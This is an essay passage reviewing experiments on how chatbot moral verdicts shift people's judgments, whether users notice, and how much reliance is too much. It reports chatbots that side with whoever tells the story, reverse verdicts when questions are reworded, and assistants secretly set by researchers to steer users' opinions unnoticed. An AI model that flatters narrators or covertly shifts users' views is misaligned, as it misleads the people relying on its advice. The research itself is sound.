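Researchers could separate most of these explanations by asking people how torn they are about a case, then randomly giving them a verdict, the reasons for it, both or neither. If the arguments persuade people, the reasons alone should influence their judgments nearly as much as the reasons and verdict together. If people defer to the chatbot, the verdict alone should have nearly as much influence as both together, however torn they were. If they want relief from indecision, the verdict should mainly influence those who said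 they couldn't decide.

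## Do users notice that the chatbot moved them?

People could correct for a verdict's influence if they noticed it, whatever made them follow the verdict. In their first ChatGPT experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Eighty per cent said they would. Only 67% thought the same of the other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

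Advice can shift a group's answers a good deal even when most people in the group answer as they would have anyway. The 80% figure and the finding that people's answers tended to agree with the advice they had read can therefore both be true, although Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* presents them as conflicting.

### How many people changed their verdict?

Suppose that b% of people would endorse pushing the stranger without any advice. Advice in favour brings another u% of the group over to "right", and advice against takes v% over to "wrong". If nobody moves against the advice, then

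share endorsing after advice to push = b + u

share endorsing after advice not to push = b − v

The gap between the groups, D, is u + v. If the groups are the same size, the average share of people whose verdict changed is (u + v) ÷ 2, or D ÷ 2.

ChatGPT's advice opened a gap of 38 points in the bridge dilemma, so it changed the verdicts of about 19% of the people who read it. The other 81% would have judged the same without it. If everyone had known exactly what the advice did to them, about 81% would therefore have said so, and 80% did. The 80% figure alone is no evidence that anyone underestimated anything. (This calculation and the others below based on the percentages are not the researchers' own.)

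The match is less exact than it looks, because the 80% pools both dilemmas and both advisors. In the bridge dilemma, the gap for the "moral advisor" was 55 points, which implies that about 28% changed their verdict. In the switch dilemma, the test statistics suggest gaps of very roughly 26 points for each advisor, which implies that about 13% did. The average across the four combinations of dilemma and advisor is about 18%, so accounting for the pooling doesn't support the usual reading.

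If some people do move against the advice, more than D ÷ 2 have changed their verdict. Moving against the advice seems to be rare when the advice is sensible. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The experiment didn't test moral dilemmas, though, and people did move against the absurd advice about sentient laptops.

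D ÷ 2 also leaves out people whose confidence changed but whose verdict didn't. A participant who went from being sure that pushing is wrong to only leaning that way could truthfully say she would have made the same judgment.

### The gap that shouldn't be there

Combining the two answers gives better evidence. If a participant called pushing right but said she would have judged differently without the advice, her hypothetical judgment is that pushing is wrong. Krügel and colleagues compared these hypothetical judgments between groups that had received opposite advice. Participants received their advice at random, so without it the groups should have judged alike. If participants could tell how the advice had affected them, the hypothetical judgments should not have differed between the groups.

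The hypothetical judgments still differed depending on the advice, for both advisors and in both dilemmas (p < 0.01 in each case). For ChatGPT, the gap didn't shrink detectably.

The table shows why this matters more than the 80%. The shares who endorsed pushing in the bridge dilemma after ChatGPT's advice, 63% and 25%, are actual results, but the 40% who would have endorsed it without advice is an assumption. The rows differ only in which participants say "I would have judged differently".

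| Who says so | Share who say so | Hypothetical endorsement, advised to push | Hypothetical endorsement, advised not to | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the people whose verdict changed | 19% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| A random fifth of everyone | 20% | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| As many people who rejected the advice as followed it | 20% | 63% | 25% | 38 |

About four in five people say "the same" in every row, but only in the first do they know what happened to them.

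The reported result looks most like the last row, which is strange because it includes people who rejected the advice yet say they would have agreed with it if they had never read it. Some may have been reacting against a chatbot, but others may have found the question confusing or clicked through it. The gap may also have shrunk by an amount too small to detect, or fewer than 20% of the people advised by ChatGPT may have said they would have judged differently, and either would make the answers less odd. So the gap is evidence that people couldn't identify the influence, but some of it may reflect careless answers to a hard question.

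The one clear exception was the moral advisor in the bridge dilemma, where the gap shrank. Those participants had more influence to admit. They may also have found a moral advisor a more respectable reason for changing their minds than a chatbot, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report causes that seem plausible to them.

Krügel and colleagues' exclusions raise a more serious doubt. Dropping the people who failed the two checks may have created part of the original gap between the advice groups. If so, the participants who account for that part would be right to say they would have judged the same without the advice, yet their hypothetical judgments would still differ by advice. The exclusions could therefore make people look both more influenced and less aware than they were.

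### Looking consistent, forgetting, or coming to agree

Even if the remaining gap is real, participants may have known more than they admitted. Someone who has just said it is right to push a man to his death may not want to add that a screenshot determined her answer. Because the survey was online, she may have worried less about what the experimenters thought of her, but people also like to seem consistent to themselves.

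She may also have had no earlier opinion to remember. In the questionnaire that Krügel and colleagues published, the dilemma and ChatGPT's answer appeared on the same screen. Any leaning she had before reading the answer lasted a few seconds, and nobody recorded it. Wolfe and Williams' readers misremembered beliefs they had written down, and a passing inclination is probably harder to remember. If she had no leaning, she had to answer the counterfactual question by guessing, and the obvious guess was her current opinion.

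Krügel and colleagues favour a third reading, that participants adopted ChatGPT's stance as their own. This is plausible, particularly for people who found its argument convincing and assumed they would have thought of it themselves. But adoption explains the gap only if people also lose track of where the stance came from, and someone can sincerely adopt a view and still know its source. Many people can name the book or teacher that changed their mind about eating meat.

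Researchers could separate the first reading from the others by paying participants to predict how a group without advice had judged the dilemma. A person who only wants to look consistent has no reason to distort that prediction. If participants' predictions still differed according to the advice they received, they would no longer be able to tell how the case looks without it.

The comparison with other participants is less informative because, as with Pronin and colleagues' Princeton students, it can't show whether people were too generous to themselves or too hard on everyone else. The 67% is also the share of participants who thought the others would have made the same judgment, not an estimate of how many would have.

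### What people report in other experiments

In their third study, Landes and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they would have given the same answer regardless of AdviceAI's recommendation. Average agreement was almost identical across the groups that saw good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons (p = 0.94). Yet the group that saw no reasons had moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the group that saw absurd reasons had moved about 7 points away from it.

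The two groups moved equally far, and the question didn't ask in which direction, so the two averages should have been about equal if everyone had reported the size of the influence accurately. The similar averages therefore don't show that participants were unaware that the chatbot had moved them. The group that saw good reasons moved about 10 points, and a difference of 3 points is probably too small to show up in answers to such a question. Participants did differ by group in how far they said AdviceAI's reasons had made them rethink, so what they had read had at least some effect on their reports.

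Landes and colleagues recorded each person's judgment before and after the advice, so they could check whether those who moved furthest were less likely to say that they would have answered the same without it. This would be a better test than comparing averages, and it would take no new experiment because the data are public. It would still be imperfect, because people's answers also move for other reasons. In the second study, participants who read altruistic advice changed their answers by 14.8 points on average in one direction or the other, but the average shift towards the advice was only about 6 to 12 points.

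Wolff offers some evidence that self-reports reflect actual changes of mind. In his fourth study, people who rated the advice as more helpful were more likely to revise their first choice. Calling advice helpful isn't the same as saying it changed your mind, and people may have called it helpful because they had just followed it. Still, the pattern suggests that participants had some sense of when advice had mattered.

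The donation experiment is better evidence against the idea that people generally underestimate a chatbot's influence on them. Maier and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT-5.5 reported that the advice changed their minds more than people who talked to a human reported, but the two groups' donations didn't differ detectably. If anything, users overestimated the chatbot's influence relative to the human's.

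But that result is fragile. The difference in reported change only just reached significance (p = 0.048). Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person, and among them the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot also told people more about the charity, so some who reported a change may have meant that it changed how they thought about malaria nets, not how much they gave. And the comparison is between two advisors, so people could have underestimated the influence of both. The experiment does count against the idea that people are especially reluctant to admit a chatbot's influence.

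Teng and colleagues infer the opposite from indirect evidence. Their participants rated the chatbot that steered their moral judgments as no more convincing and no less likeable than the one that chatted about harmless topics, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. But participants had rated the same scenario about five minutes earlier, so many may have noticed that their rating had changed without suspecting that anyone had planned it. People can also find a chat about a harmless topic, such as cats, convincing. Teng and colleagues could have learned more by asking participants directly whether they had noticed the influence.

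### Writing assistants with an opinion

Influence should be harder to notice when an AI system only suggests how to finish a sentence than when it gives a verdict, which users can easily see.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant that suggested text whenever they paused and was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is either good or bad, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side.

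In a later survey, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by about as much in the opposite direction. Only about 14% of people guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so few seem to have been trying to please the researchers.

Participants then rated the assistant. The answers depended on whether it had argued for a view they already held:

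| | Assistant agreed with them | Assistant disagreed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Thought it had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

The first row is clear evidence that many people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. More than half of those who disagreed with the assistant still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

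The second row has the same problem as the 80% figure. The favourable assistant added 10 points to the share who said that social media is good, so most people may have given the same answer without it, and a majority who deny being influenced aren't necessarily mistaken. About three in four participants accepted at least some of the assistant's text, while 20–34% thought it had inspired or changed their argument. That gap is stronger evidence of unnoticed influence, although some participants may have accepted only words they were about to type.

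The most useful evidence comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task. Participants had been randomly assigned to an assistant, so the groups' earlier beliefs should have been similar. But the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for current opinions. If the two figures are comparable, around two-thirds of the change in opinion also appeared in what participants remembered believing before. That is close to the three-quarters that Wolfe and Williams' readers failed to remember, and here the memory error appeared within minutes.

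How the assistant changed opinions is less certain. If people had been gradually won over by its arguments, the effect should have grown as they wrote, but it was already there in the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. People would then find the influence hard to notice, because their evidence for the new opinion would be their own words.

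*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended the work in two experiments with 2,582 people. A 2024 version was titled *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics were closer to moral questions. They included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of it.

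Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had also warned participants, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". This fits Wilson and Brekke's account of correction.

### Does failing to notice make people rely more?

The donation experiment suggests that people may not resist an influence even when they notice it. Among those who talked to ChatGPT-5.5, people who said it had changed their minds more also tended to rate its advice as more convincing (a correlation of 0.35) and of higher quality (0.31). They were hardly more likely to think that it had tried to manipulate them (0.07). People who ask for advice usually want it to affect them, so they may be pleased to notice that it did.

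People's impressions of a chatbot also don't reliably reveal who has changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise someone facing a dilemma. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything, so participants had little to notice. Compared with reading fixed AI-written considerations, the conversations shifted participants' priorities away from social values and towards personal interests. How participants perceived the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted.

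People who don't notice that a chatbot moved them could still end up relying on it more if they consult it more than once. Suppose the woman with the laptop starts at 20, the chatbot's answer amounts to 80, and she discounts that answer to a weight of 0.3. She moves to 38. If she remembers that the chatbot moved her there, she will see that getting the same answer again gives her no new information. If she thinks 38 was her own view all along, she may treat the repeated answer as a second opinion and move 30% of the remaining distance, to about 51. A third consultation would take her to about 59.

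After n consultations, the total weight is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

With w = 0.3 and n = 3, that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. She has moved about two-thirds of the way to the chatbot's view, even though she discounted its advice every time. She may also believe that she and the chatbot reached similar conclusions independently, which would make her surer than she should be.

This is the clearest way the two older findings could combine to produce heavy reliance, but nobody has tested it with moral verdicts. It requires the earlier shift to last until the next consultation, and the evidence on that is mixed. The shifts that Teng and colleagues measured were still there after two weeks. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the shift had almost disappeared by the next task, though that task involved a different dilemma and no chatbot.

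### Showing people how far they moved

To test whether noticing helps, researchers would have to show people how the chatbot influenced them and give them a chance to undo it. No published experiment on moral verdicts seems to have done this. Naaman's warnings come closest, but they described the assistant's bias, not the user's change of opinion.

Participants could rate a dilemma from 0 to 100, read a bare verdict for or against, chosen by coin toss, and rate the dilemma again. Researchers would then ask participants what their second rating would have been without the verdict. A numerical answer is better than the yes-or-no answer collected in 2022 because researchers can compare how much people think the verdict moved them with how much it actually moved them on average. The study would also need a group that rates the dilemma twice without advice.

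Next, half of the participants who received a verdict would see their first and second ratings side by side, with the average change among people who got no advice. Separately, half would be told about the coin toss, which gives them a reason to want to undo the verdict's effect. Everyone could then revise their answer. The verdicts should come without arguments, because someone who has read a good argument may reasonably keep the opinion it gave her, however the researchers chose the argument.

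If people fail to correct mainly because they don't know how far they have moved, those who learn only about the coin toss should correct too little, and those who also see their ratings should close most of the gap between the opposite verdicts. If the gap stays open even then, the main obstacle is something else. Judging by how much answers varied in Landes and colleagues' second study, researchers would need about 170 people in each of the eight groups given a verdict, nearly 1,400 in all, to have a good chance of detecting that seeing their ratings had halved a 24-point gap.

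## How much weight would be too much?

A user who knew exactly how far a verdict had moved her would still have to decide whether it had moved her too far, because the weight of advice measures only how much people rely on an advisor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls measuring appropriate reliance "a more complex challenge". Researchers usually judge reliance by whether the advice is accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

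That definition works when someone can check the answers, but nobody can look up whether it is wrong to sell a promised laptop to a stranger. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and if they do, experts don't agree on how to find it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that gave moral guidance after learning from one medical ethicist's judgments of sample cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks.

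Anyone who claims that users rely too much on a chatbot's moral verdicts therefore has to name another standard. They could ask whether the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded, whether the advice is better than the user's own judgment, or whether people should take anyone's word on a moral matter at all.

### Advice that reverses when the question is reworded

A verdict tells a user something about her case only if the chatbot is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. For someone who wonders whether an action is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

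odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if the action is wrong ÷ chance of this verdict if it isn't)

If the wording of the question determines the chatbot's answer, the chatbot is as likely to give that verdict when it is wrong as when it is right, so the verdict doesn't change the odds. Any weight on the verdict is then too much, although the chatbot's argument may still contain a point that the user can check for herself.

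The woman with the laptop asked whether it would be wrong to back out, and the chatbot said no. A chatbot that tends to answer no might also have said no if she had asked whether it would be all right to back out.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this habit in most of the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They gave the models and people logically equivalent versions of dilemmas. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

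The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. When helping others required a change of course, models and people both chose to help about half the time. When helping only required carrying on as before, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, while people still did so about half the time.

A preference for inaction is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a preference for "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting to be told to kill it to end its suffering. In the other, he will kill it unless someone stops him. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. That is inconsistent if only the outcome matters, but someone who thinks we are more responsible for what we do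 than for what we allow could defend both answers. A preference for "no" can lead a model to say that an action is neither wrong nor all right, which is much harder to defend.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models, mostly small or old, on 218 dilemmas they had selected for being contested. The models chose inaction in both versions between 6% and 55% of the time.

#### Newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, collecting about 1.35 million answers. The form of the question biased every model in at least one way. With extended reasoning switched off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on that test, but it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed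 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases.

The results were more encouraging when Huang let the models answer in their own words, as a user would. The models committed to one side in 97.5% of responses, so current chatbots do give verdicts on dilemmas when asked for a decision. Those verdicts also largely matched the models' ratings when they scored each option separately, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the yes–no problem may therefore come from requiring a one-word answer.

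Huang never changed the stories, but users tell theirs in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had a model retell 2,939 conflicts from Reddit and gave the results to four older models, including GPT-4.1. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as it changes when the same question is asked again. Changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", changed the verdict 24.3% of the time. The models chose among five verdicts, two of which cleared the narrator, so some of these changes were slight. Changes were more common in ambiguous cases, which are presumably the ones people most want help with.

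A model's answer can also depend on the date. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" in the switch dilemma. It answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time nine days later, though neither the model version nor the prompt had changed. When asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time. The answers to the two questions don't necessarily conflict, because an action can be permissible without being what one should do, and GPT-4o mostly gave no clear answer to the "should" question. In the bridge dilemma, it almost never endorsed pushing the stranger in any of the four wordings.

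#### What a partly consistent chatbot deserves

A chatbot that sometimes reverses still deserves some weight. Suppose it has a settled view in 70% of cases and is right in 80% of those. In the other 30%, the wording decides, so the verdict is right half the time. Overall it is right in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

of cases. A user who asks once should be 71% confident in the verdict if she had no view before. If she asks again with the question turned round, she can do better. A verdict that holds deserves 80% confidence, and one that reverses leaves her at 50%.

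ChatGPT's contradictory answers of 2022 would fail such a check, so by this standard the whole implied weight of 0.38 was too much. The same is true of every experiment in which researchers choose the verdict at random, since such a verdict carries no information about the case. But the participants saw only one answer and had no reason to suspect it was random, so they were not necessarily careless in giving it more weight than it deserved.

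Passing the check isn't enough to make a chatbot trustworthy, because its verdicts could be consistently wrong or biased. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model until its verdicts stayed the same when they reordered the material. When the model heard the same conflict from each side, it still sided with the teller both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before the training. The woman with the laptop could reword her question ten times and get the same answer each time because every version was her own account.

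### Advice that is better than the user's own judgment

If the chatbot is a better judge than the user, discounting its advice is the mistake. The optimal-weight formula for factual estimates can be turned round to show when an observed weight w becomes too much. That happens when

σ²(chatbot) ÷ σ²(user) > (1 − w) ÷ w

The table applies this to three of the implied weights from earlier experiments. It assumes for the sake of argument that moral judgments contain measurable errors and that the chatbot's errors are independent of the user's.

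| Experiment | Implied weight | Too much if the chatbot's error variance, divided by the user's, is above |
|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, everyday dilemmas judged twice | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Bridge, 2022, with argument | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Bridge, 2023, without argument | 0.54 | 0.9 |

The participants who judged everyday dilemmas relied too much on the chatbot only if it was a far worse judge than they were. Those who read a bare verdict about the bridge relied on it slightly too much if it was exactly as good a judge as they were.

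Nobody has measured these variances, but researchers have asked people to rate chatbots' moral answers. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without naming the source. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates, which made the comparison easy for GPT-4 to win.

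In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, the ethicist Appiah. They had 900 people rate advice from Appiah or GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from his column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced.

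The Decoder's headline goes further than the result. A rating for moral correctness measures whether the rater agrees, so advice that repeats a common mistake will score well. Raters may also favor good writing, and the reply to Aharoni and colleagues argues that style explained GPT-4's advantage. A rater who sees only one answer to each dilemma also cannot tell whether the model would have said the opposite if the question were reworded. Cheung and colleagues found the yes–no bias in models including GPT-4o, which outscored Appiah.

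A model's skill in defending its verdict is no better a guide. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models answered critical questions about their moral arguments well, even though the same models had failed tests of whether their verdicts were coherent.

Training on people's approval may have caused some of the bias. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the version of Llama 3.1 that its makers had fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version without fine-tuning. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had "induced the biases" (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

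If people can recognise good moral advice more often than not, the advice they rate higher is probably somewhat better, and a model that outscored Appiah is unlikely to be a far worse judge than the average participant. That makes it hard to call a weight of 0.24 over-reliance by this standard. The ratings are too weak as evidence to settle whether 0.54 is too high.

### Taking the chatbot's word for it

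Some philosophers think it is wrong to take another person's word on a moral question even when that person is reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) starts with Google Maps, which lets him get around New York without knowing its streets, and he sees nothing wrong with depending on it. He then imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. Many people feel uneasy about depending on the app, even if they suppose its answers are always right.

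Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deference leaves a person without moral understanding. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

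According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath both argued in 2009 that deference is also incompatible with morally worthy action. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend told her to, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Howell's own concern, as *Okay Google, should I punch my friend?* (2019) summarises it, is that deferring shows a lack of virtue or makes virtue harder to acquire.

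*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on others' moral judgment all the time and are often right to. In one of its cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whether it would be fair for Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than Sara's. They have good reason to ask, since they would benefit from a "yes" and may not trust their own judgment, and the friend may be better at recognising unfairness. A doctor asks a colleague to look at an X-ray for the same reasons.

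Sliwa thinks the troubling examples disturb us for other reasons. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, and we are disturbed because he needed to ask.

A defender of Hills can answer that taking advice needn't mean deferring. If the friend points out something Tom and Sara missed, they can judge its importance for themselves. But in Sliwa's example, the couple know all the relevant facts, including that Tom's parents would happily pay, and still can't tell whether asking is fair. If they then accept the friend's view, they are deferring, and it is hard to see what they have done wrong.

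David Enoch, whom *A plea for moral deference* lists with Sliwa as a defender of deference, based his 2014 argument on the risk of harming others. If deferring to someone makes a person less likely to wrong anybody, then when she refuses to defer, she puts her own understanding ahead of the people she might hurt. This is the hardest argument for Hills to answer, because the uncle who loses his laptop gains nothing from his niece thinking the question through alone.

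Howell's concern is harder for Enoch to answer, because it is about a habit and Enoch's argument is about a single decision. A person who defers every time may lower the risk today but be helpless when she has to judge quickly by herself. Sliwa answers that advice can train judgment, as when a junior doctor learns from a senior one's reading of X-rays. In later work, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, so advice that improves this ability adds to understanding. It is plausible that advice helps in this way when someone compares each verdict with her own attempt at judging the case, but much less plausible when she never makes an attempt.

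Both sides assume that the advisor is reliable, and a chatbot may not be. Sliwa recommends asking someone who doesn't share one's bias. The woman with the laptop stands to gain $150, so she has good reason to distrust her own judgment, but a chatbot that has only her account and tends to favor the narrator is a poor way to correct for her bias.

This standard also needs evidence that the weight of advice can't provide. In the 2023 bridge experiment, ChatGPT's bare verdict influenced people at least as much as an argued one. The implied weight would be 0.54 whether participants simply took ChatGPT's word or the verdict made them look at the case again and find reasons of their own. For Hills, all of that influence was too much in the first situation, and none of it was in the second.

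### One verdict, judged by each standard

The woman with the laptop moved from 20 to 50 after a verdict that amounted to 80, so she gave the verdict a weight of one half. Suppose she asked the question both ways and the chatbot gave the same verdict each time. Suppose also that its error variance in such cases is a third of hers, and that she relied on the verdict without considering whether her uncle really could find another laptop.

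| Standard | Where she should have ended up | Her answer of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Anywhere the verdict's quality justifies | No objection |
| Quality | 65, a weight of three quarters | 15 points too little |
| Manner, according to Hills | 20, until she sees the reasons for herself | 30 points too much |

If the chatbot had reversed its verdict when she reworded the question, her best answer by the quality standard would have changed too. While she knew only that the chatbot was usually the better judge, that answer would have been 65. After seeing the reversal, she would have known that it was not a reliable judge of this case, and she should have gone back to 20. Consistency and quality therefore stop conflicting when the user has enough information about the particular case.

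More information about the chatbot's record won't settle the conflict with Hills, because the woman can know that the chatbot is right without knowing why. Information about her uncle might settle it. If she rings him and learns that he has seen a similar laptop for the same price, she can move to 65 because of what he told her, and neither standard gives her a reason to stay at 50.
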